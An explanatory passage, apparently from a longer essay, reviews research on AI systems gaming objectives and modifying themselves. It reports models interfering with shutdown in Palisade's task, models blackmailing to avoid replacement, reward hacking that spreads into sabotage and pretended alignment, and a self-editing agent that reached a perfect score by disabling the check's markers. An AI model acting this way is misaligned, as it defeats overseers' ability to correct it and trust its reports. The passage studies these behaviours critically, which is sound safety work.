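The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of choosing among its answers. True reward follows a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), that also rises and then falls. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, it would peak at about d = 2.7 and return to zero at about d = 7.4. These distances aren't comparable with those in the table, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement.

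Gao and colleagues think true reward falls mostly because the proxy misjudges answers unlike those in its training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, for instance, the proxy might rate a rambling ten-page answer above a good short one, because it was not trained on anything so long. Harder optimisation finds more of these unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues compare this kind of error with the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Ordinary random noise in the ratings would not explain the fall. Choosing the top-rated answer would then partly reward luck, so true reward would rise more slowly than the rating, but it would still rise.

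One comparison bears on the third premise, that more capability pushes the objective past the point where a higher score still means a better result. The researchers optimised two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with. True reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model in both cases. The gap between the proxy's rating and the true reward was also almost the same, so the larger model was no better at exploiting the proxy.

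That is some evidence against the third premise, but it comes from only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards. Neither model could have worked out how its judge operated and set out to fool it. Gao and colleagues expect that their curves may break down once models can do this. They also point out that their experiment leaves out a second gap, between the judgements people give and what people want, since the gold model has no preferences separate from its judgements.

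The formula for reinforcement learning suggests that replacing the proxy regularly would help, much as regular updates helped the road agent. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra true reward of βd ln k. With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 5, true reward would be about 1.0 with one proxy and about 4.4 with four. This calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

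### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in these methods, even though the chatbot has no separate judge to exploit. With GPT-4 judging the answers, quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The general pattern therefore seems more secure than either formula. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

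Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest true reward the proxies could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If one ignores the constants in the fitted curve, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40 per cent.

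For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the logarithm alone fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. The pattern held when about a third of the judgements had random errors. According to the theory behind the curve, the amount of optimisation worth doing also grows with the logarithm of the data. If so, a company that optimises much harder each year without collecting far more comparisons would eventually pass the peak. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human judges, or by training a model instead of selecting from its answers.

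A faulty judge can do more damage in a loop than in a single test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly edited an AI agent's instructions to raise its score from an automated judge. One test case had the wrong label, which made the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes. The program therefore deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. In a single test, the same error would have produced only one wrong score.

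### Tasks that call for balance

In all these experiments, people or programs decided how hard to optimise. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked whether language models become maximisers by themselves when a task calls for moderation. They tested two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each. After every step, the model received its latest figures and a reward.

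In one task, the model harvested food from a stock that grew back. In another, it had to keep a quantity close to a target despite random disturbances, as the body does with its temperature. A harder version had two such quantities. In the remaining task, the model divided a limited harvest between two goods. More of either good was always better, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so the best strategy was to collect similar amounts of both.

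Both models could usually control a single quantity. With two, they often began well and then added more and more to one of them. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. Apart from a few interruptions, it continued like this until it was adding 325 at step 99. The quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target. In the harvesting task with two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its first few harvests fairly evenly, but from step 11 it gave everything to one good. It ended with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, although GPT-4o mini still drifted to one good in at least one trial with the hint.

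Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that these models may look balanced on the surface but have an underlying bias towards pursuing one thing without limit. The runs do look that way, but the tasks rewarded the right behaviour. A model lost reward when it overshot its target or neglected the second good. These models therefore scored badly, unlike the paperclip maximiser, which does harm because it is good at raising its score. The models' failures are weak evidence that a competent optimiser of a bad objective would behave in the same way.

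The researchers suggest several other explanations, of which *self-imitation* seems to fit the first example best. After a few steps, the text the model reads includes its own record of 15, 20 and 25, and the obvious next number is 30. Researchers could test this by removing the model's past actions from that text, leaving only the current figures and the instructions. If the runaway growth stopped, a drive to maximise would be an unlikely cause.

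It is also unclear how common these failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs to illustrate the kinds of failure but gave no overall rates, and some trials went well to the end. They have made the full data available, so others could calculate the rates. Two small models from 2024 are a poor guide to current ones, and the same tests on models trained with far more reinforcement learning would be more informative.

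### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Other researchers have looked for instrumental goals, the subject of the fourth premise. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned largely through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with models trained mainly on human preferences. They expected the first kind to adopt instrumental goals more readily. They describe cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked, as instrumental convergence would predict. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results cannot show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

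The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025, Palisade gave language models a short series of arithmetic problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. It could accept this and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model managed to keep working through the problems.

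In one version, the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. OpenAI's o4-mini still resisted in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs. Other models behaved differently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) singles out one model and argues that most results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, thought that unclear instructions could explain the behaviour. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's own models, as it worked through Palisade's task. The model seemed to be making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. It often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, which is understandable because the arithmetic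 was trivial and the notice was the only surprise. The resistance disappeared once the researchers stated clearly that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini.

A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments with o4-mini in December 2025. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's experiment. The participant attributes the difference to the small sample, although the gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, the model never resisted in another 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The new instructions changed several parts of the prompt at once, so it is impossible to tell from these runs which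 change mattered.

Given these results, a general wish to survive is an unlikely explanation for what happened in Palisade's task. The Google DeepMind team also ran a version in which the shutdown came only after the model had finished its work, and the models complied every time. By then, resisting could no longer help them finish the arithmetic, but a wish to survive would have given them as much reason to resist as before. Palisade's researchers and their critics largely agree that the behaviour had more to do with completing the task than with survival.

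People disagree about how reassuring this is. Those who worry about instrumental convergence see a model that interferes with a shutdown to finish some arithmetic as a small version of Russell's coffee robot, and they think its mundane motive makes little difference. Others are reassured that one clear sentence removed the behaviour. They argue that if developers can state which instructions come first, and models obey, then a dangerous instrumental goal is a fault that people can correct.

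This result is less reassuring if an instruction prevents only the shortcuts it names. The successful wording mentioned shutdown explicitly, and people would not think of every shortcut that might help with a long task, just as the town council did not think to protect its repair budget. A better test would give models a general rule, such as never doing anything their developers would object to if they understood it, and then offer them shortcuts that the rule does not name. If models followed the general rule as reliably as the specific one, the optimists would have a much stronger case.

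One experiment is harder to explain by task completion. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models acting as email assistants in a fictional company would resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Most did so even when they were given no particular goal and told that the replacement had exactly the same priorities. An agent that cared only about its objective would have had no reason to object to such a replacement. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behaviour came from a wish to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The scenario was also quite dramatic, so the models may partly have been continuing a familiar story about an AI under threat.

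Neither experiment supports a forecast of catastrophe without further argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will probably resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The existing evidence supports the first claim, but whether it supports the second depends on how models weigh a shutdown instruction when the stakes are enormous. In Palisade's task, only the completion of a few arithmetic problems was at stake.

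### Cheating that spreads

So far the results look more like single-minded work on a task, or confusion, than hostility. An experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) fits this description less well. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where they knew cheating was possible. As expected, it learned to cheat.

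The model also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing coding tests. It reasoned about malicious goals, sometimes in openly hostile terms, and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. In some tests it pretended to share its developers' values. It sometimes tried to sabotage the researchers' own code when they gave it that code to work on. Further safety training with ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

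Simple maximisation doesn't explain the wider misbehaviour, because the training rewarded only passing the tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The tasks and rewards were the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from what cheating implied about the kind of assistant the model was supposed to be. In human writing, characters who cheat when they know it is wrong often lie and sabotage as well, while someone who exploits a loophole with permission is just playing a game. Tice and colleagues' experiments on training text make this explanation more plausible.

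A single objective could therefore lead to behaviour that looks like revolt, the older fear, even if nobody has mistreated the machine. This complicates the argument about indifference, because the harm from a bad proxy may not stay confined to what the proxy omits. A help-line agent that learned to close complaints dishonestly might also start deceiving the engineers who inspect it, even though this would not improve its score.

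It is less clear that the model in the experiment was hostile in the sense of wanting harm for its own sake. Its hostile sentences are weak evidence, as they were for the chatbot facing shutdown. Sabotage is better evidence, but making cheating harder to detect could also help a model that cares about its score. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by arranging for sabotage to lower the model's score, which is the same kind of test as for the chatbot.

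MacDiarmid and colleagues also made cheating easy to learn by supplying information about it and choosing tasks that allowed it. The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour under realistic training, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when developers are trying to prevent it. Developers can apparently reduce the spread either by stopping the cheating or by describing it differently, even though the model goes on cheating in the second case.

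### Incoherence on long tasks

All the interpretations above assume that a misbehaving model is pursuing a goal, even one as small as finishing a list of sums. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running models many times on the same question to see whether their mistakes were erratic or consistent, as they would be if the models were pursuing a steady goal.

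Hägele and colleagues separated the two kinds of mistake using a standard statistical result, that average squared error equals the square of the *bias* plus the *variance*. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a robot should pour 100 millilitres of water. If it pours 110 every time, its squared error is 100, all from bias. If it pours 105 half the time and 125 the other half, the average is 115, so the squared bias is 225, the variance is 100 and the total is 325. They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 in the first case and about 31 per cent in the second.

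The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

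Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent or more so, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The models seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

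This is evidence against the simplest version of the paperclip story, in which an AI system works steadily towards the wrong goal for months. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents.

An increase in the share of error that comes from variance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic. If a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 while its variance falls from 3 to 1, both kinds of error have shrunk, but its error-incoherence has risen from 25 to 50 per cent. Part of the trend could come from bias falling faster than variance. Variance may also be easier to reduce than bias. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for questions with fixed answers, but an agent can't use it on an action it has already taken, such as sending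 an email.

If each run settles into its own pattern, these results can be reconciled with Pihlakas and Kuriakose's claim that their models failed in systematic ways. A model might put everything into one good in one trial, favour the other in the next, and balance the two in a third. A single run could then look like determined maximisation even though behaviour varied widely across thirty runs. Runs also differ in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. According to the Vending-Bench paper's abstract, quoted in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course. In those runs, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered.

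The tasks in Hägele and colleagues' study had good measures of success, which is the study's main limit for the argument about a single objective. A multiple-choice question has a right answer, and the researchers believe that none of their scores left out anything important. They divide bias into a part caused by the model's failure to pursue its training objective and a part caused by the objective's failure to match what people wanted. More capable models should reduce the first part and the variance, but greater capability does not correct a badly chosen objective. The researchers therefore worry that the second part would come to dominate where the training objective is poor. The incoherence of present models would then protect people from a bad objective only until models could pursue it consistently.

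## Experiments with systems that modify themselves

In the experiments above, people decided how to train the models and what to tell them. An agent that edits itself takes over part of that work. If edits are selected by test score, any fault in the test can shape the agent's design. Researchers mostly study this with coding agents, because rewriting one's own program is a coding task.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

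*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The agent had to fix faults in real software projects from SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks each fix with tests the agent cannot see. Each round of self-modification had five steps.

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05, and one that solves half but already has four children gets 0.1.
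2. A separate language model reads a record of the parent failing at a task and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough, and on a further 140 if it is among the best.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

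Only about half of the children could still edit code, but after 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, a second run raised the score from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The full-benchmark result is probably the better guide, since an agent that comes first out of dozens on 50 tasks is likely to have been a bit lucky.

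Most of the edits were ones a sensible programmer might have tried. The agent learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, to attempt a task several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. It improved only its scaffold, while the weights of the underlying models, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same.

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

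| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The third row matters most for the argument's first premise, that the agent can improve itself. When the starting agent made every edit, so that the editor never improved, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. About a third of the gain on SWE-bench depended on recursive self-improvement, and the rest came from searching for better scaffolds. On the Polyglot sample, recursive self-improvement added 10 points, or five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent and varied little, but a firm comparison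 would also need repeated runs of the version with the fixed editor.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Gains of about one percentage point are weak evidence that the improvements generalise, although Zhang and colleagues take them as further evidence that they do.

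The system takes its name from the machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, which must prove that each rewrite is beneficial before making it. It derives the proof from axioms describing its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues gave up proof because, for most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove a benefit in practice. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one model and confuse another. A benchmark is much easier to use, but it provides evidence only about tasks similar to the ones it contains. Neither method checks whether the goal is a good one. In *2006* (2007), a later account of the machine, the user chooses the utility function, so a Gödel machine running the help line could prove that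 its rewrites close more complaints even if those rewrites make the customers worse off.

### A perfect score without the fix

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes claimed to have used a tool and made up the result. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a checking program flagged the text as an imitated tool call.

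The highest possible score was 2. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 honestly. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, including removing invented tool calls from the text. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by no longer writing the markers the check relied on, not by solving the problem. It did this despite instructions to leave the markers alone, and even though the researchers had hidden the checking program from it. Agents cheated this way more often when the researchers didn't hide the program.

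The agent may not have intended to cheat. Its edit replaced the markers with a more structured record of tool use, which a programmer might do just to tidy up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to exploit its reward over many attempts, but here a single edit that defeated the check, deliberately or by accident, was enough for the scoring rule to reward it.

A loop that judges agents by one score can't distinguish a repaired fault from a disabled check. It also tries many edits, and disabling a check is often easier than repairing a fault, especially when the fault lies in weights the agent cannot change. A cheat can also spread, because an agent that used it to get a high but imperfect score would be likely to be selected as a parent, and its descendants would inherit the cheat. One remedy is a second check that plays no part in selection. In the main experiments, the researchers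 read the logs and code changes themselves and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. This was a real possibility, because the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests.

A system can also get worse while its score rises, even if it disables nothing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that face a time limit. Suppose a program can solve nine out of ten tasks given enough time, but only two of them within a minute. Later versions are faster on some tasks but can no longer solve some of the slow ones.

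| Version | Solved within a minute | Solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

A test with a one-minute limit would accept every update, even though each one reduces the number of tasks the program can solve. A longer limit would reveal the decline. The proof shows that a chain of improvements is not necessarily an improvement overall. However, it establishes only that such chains exist, and real agents may seldom follow one.

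### Safety that nobody scored

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main tests measured only coding ability. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to safety when agents change themselves to get better at something else. They looked at changes to an agent's memory, workflow, model weights and tools.

Among the experiments on memory, the largest change occurred in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Nobody had changed the model's weights or given it harmful examples. However, a long prompt of coding advice might reduce refusals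 whoever wrote it. Researchers could test this by giving the model equally long notes from a human programmer.

In another test, a customer service agent learned from its ratings over 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety declined sharply. This case resembles that of the help-line agent, except that the bad lesson came from a single event. The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulation with one model and 10 test questions at each check. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models memories of past experiences in which a shortcut had worked well. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut against the interests of users or the business in more than 60 per cent of the 40 cases,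 and none did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment measures how readily models follow a bad lesson, not how often they would learn one.

In the workflow test, a program searched over 20 rounds for a better way to organise an agent's work on coding problems. The winning design made three separate attempts and combined them. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. Arithmetic may explain much of this. If each attempt refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse only 4.8 per cent of the time. A final step that selects the most detailed answer will then usually have a harmful one to select. The search didn't need to make the model less cautious to produce this result, and nobody reading the workflow would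 have seen anything alarming in it.

The test on weights used models that wrote their own practice problems and then trained on them. Their safety, measured every 10 steps, declined gradually over 200 training steps. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and had not been trained as assistants beforehand, so the effect on a finished chatbot could be larger or smaller. The results on tools are weaker evidence about self-modification. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, but there was no earlier, safer version to compare them with.

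Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below its original level. Shao and colleagues make a good case that safety can decline through several routes when the score does not include it. Most of their comparisons involve only one system and a few rounds, so they are a poor basis for estimating how fast safety would decline elsewhere.

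### A meter for drift

One way to keep safety from declining unnoticed is to measure the change as it happens and stop the loop in time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a *goal drift index* for this purpose in *SAHOO*. It combines changes in the meaning of a model's output (with a weight of 0.38), its statistical pattern (0.29), its structure (0.21) and its vocabulary (0.12). They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of improvement each. The loop stopped if the index passed 0.44, a limit they had set from trial runs.

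Quality rose by 18.3 per cent on coding, 16.8 per cent on mathematics and 3.8 per cent on questions that test truthfulness. The average index for each kind of task was between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke none of the researchers' rules on the coding and mathematics tasks but broke them 170 times on the truthfulness questions, and more than half of these violations were fabrications.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a system can improve itself recursively while staying aligned, but their evidence is weak. Their loop stops when the index rises above 0.44, so averages will tend to fall below that figure. The index also measures changes in output, not goals. It registers a large change in meaning when a model corrects a false answer, and almost none when a model repeats the same falsehood for 20 rounds. The rounds seem to have revised answers to individual tasks without rewriting the agent's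 code or weights, so this is self-improvement only in a very loose sense. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, putting the share of tasks that settled within the limit at both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent, and the number of tasks in the trial runs at both 6 and 18.

The model improved most on tasks where a program could check the answer. It improved little on tasks that were hard to check, and it broke rules only on those tasks.

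### When the test changes too

Both the drift index and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on fixed standards, which become less useful over time. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a self-improving system can overfit or exploit a fixed set of tests, and that people can't evaluate new versions quickly enough. Improving the test along with the agent could help, but a higher score might then mean only that the test has become easier.

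In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish *evaluator drift*, a change in the criteria for judging updates, from *selection distortion*, which can happen even if the criteria stay the same. For example, a teacher's marking drifts if it becomes more generous every year, while a teacher who has always given extra marks for neat handwriting distorts the results without drifting.

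Scoring an agent's earlier versions again with the current judge can reveal whether the judge's standard has drifted. Suppose the original judge gave the first version 60 and the current judge gives the tenth version 75. If the current judge gives the first version 73, only 2 of the 15 points reflect a better agent. Rescoring would not expose a bias that affects both scores, such as a teacher's bias towards neat handwriting. Detecting such a bias requires an independent standard.

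Pu and colleagues describe an experiment from 2026 in which an agent's skills and the program judging them evolved together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points that kept the judge reliable, one measure of report quality eventually passed almost every report. A separate score for the agent's skills rose at the same time, so the agent may have improved even as the measure became useless. Pu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which agents wrote their own tests. The agents could keep doing well on their own tests while doing worse on sealed outside tests. Using outside tests to decide which updates to accept reduced the damage.

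*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) makes this remedy part of the self-improvement loop. Agents and their judges both evolve, but a new judge replaces the old one only after passing a check against known correct answers that no judge controls. This should prevent the worst drift wherever correct answers exist. For a quality like courtesy on a help line, someone still has to decide what counts as correct.

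An agent can also become too closely matched to the things that evolved with it. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) examined agents that improved together with a bank of written skills, using four training methods and five benchmarks. The researchers then altered the skill banks to simulate changes that might occur after release. In the worst case, success fell 5 to 13 points below the peak, erasing 52 to 93 per cent of the gain from the skills. Testing with the original skill bank would not have revealed this weakness.

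### Longer runs and changing weights

Several later systems extend the same kind of loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, which makes sense because the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent twice went through an agent that scored worse than its parent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent edits its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it is working on a task. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, improved from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 SWE-bench tasks over 15 self-edits, at a cost of about 7,000 dollars.

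In Hyperagents (2026), the agent can also rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting. Roesner and Kohno (2026) used this system to test whether a harmful lesson could persist. According to Pu and colleagues, Roesner and Kohno included benchmark tasks in which websites had certificates that no recognised authority had signed. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect users from impostor sites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Skipping the checks presumably didn't lower scores on the clean benchmark, so selection didn't favour removing the instruction. This is the clearest evidence so far that a fault can outlast the test that produced it, although Roesner and Kohno deliberately planted the tasks.

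None of these agents changes its model's weights. Models that change their own weights normally do so by producing training material, which an ordinary training program then uses to adjust them. The self-training models that Shao and colleagues tested worked this way. MASS, a more ambitious system by Lee and colleagues (2026), alternated between searching for better workflows and fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters. The updated model then did the work, proposed the next changes and judged them.

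MASS comes closer than the Darwin Gödel Machine to the loop that Good and Yudkowsky imagined, but it ran for only two cycles. Pu and colleagues point out that the results can't distinguish better work from better self-improvement, because one model played all three roles. Having the same model propose and judge changes could also cause evaluator drift, although two cycles may be too few for it to show.

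### The price of checking a change

The expense of testing is one reason these experiments are so short. Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on only a fraction of each benchmark because full tests were too expensive. For Hyperagents, 100 rounds of self-editing used about 33 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), not counting the tests.

Smaller improvements take more tasks to detect. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If they test the old and new versions on separate tasks, they need about 400 tasks per version to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, about 1,600 for 5 points, and about 39,000 for a single point. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce these numbers considerably, but small improvements still take many tasks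 to confirm.

False alarms also add up. If each useless edit has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, a system that tries 80 of them will accept about four on average. One solution is to limit the total risk of accepting any useless edit and divide it among the attempts, for example 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on. The total then stays below 5 per cent however long the loop runs. But each later edit has to meet a stricter standard, which requires more testing.

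Better tests could reduce the cost. Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of tests that would detect when an edit changed a coding agent's behaviour. Pu and colleagues report that these sets caught 59.9 per cent of such edits, compared with 25.3 per cent for the tests that came with the software, but still missed about two in five. The sets also raised false alarms on 4 per cent of harmless edits.

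An intelligence explosion would require the gains to continue. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress tapered off early when the starting agent made all the edits. The full system kept improving for longer, but its creators leave open whether it would have continued past 80 rounds. Sahoo and colleagues found that most of the valuable improvement came in the first few rounds, and suggest stopping after five to seven. Some of the apparent gains may also come from extra computation. According to Pu and colleagues, the advantage of evolving agents over a simple search can disappear when both have the same budget.

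The best test of the first premise would give an old and a new version of the improver the same agent to work on and the same resources. If the new version produced a better agent, it would have become better at improving agents. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to have improved an improvement procedure, only four of which had made this comparison.

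## Measurements of AI speeding up AI development

The self-editing agents in these experiments ran for days or weeks on small budgets. AI companies run a much larger loop, in which staff use their best model to help build the next one. The companies and a few outsiders have tried to measure how much this speeds up the work. A speedup does not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion has begun, and a simple model from the economics of innovation helps explain why.

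### How a loop could speed up or slow down

Let A be the capability of an AI system and E the research effort spent improving it. Suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ divided by A^β. λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as capability rises. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once capability has doubled.

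Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling of capability takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |
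| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make the system about 1,000 times as capable in every row. In the top row, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process first. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Handing research over to AI is therefore not enough for an explosion, and whether one happens depends on a fairly small difference in β.

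The rows would also be hard to tell apart early on. Even in the top row, the growth rate doubles only after five doublings of capability, so somebody with a year or two of noisy data could easily mistake it for the middle row.

### When computing power runs short

AI research requires computers as well as researchers, and AI systems can't make more computers just by writing code. Suppose that effort equals labour to the power 0.4 multiplied by computing to the power 0.6. Ten times the labour on the same computers then yields only 2.5 times the effort. If labour grows with A while computing stays fixed, λ is in effect 0.4 instead of 1. With β at 0.8, each doubling of A then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

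Training also takes time. Suppose a new model requires nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, and even instant research would leave the three months of training.

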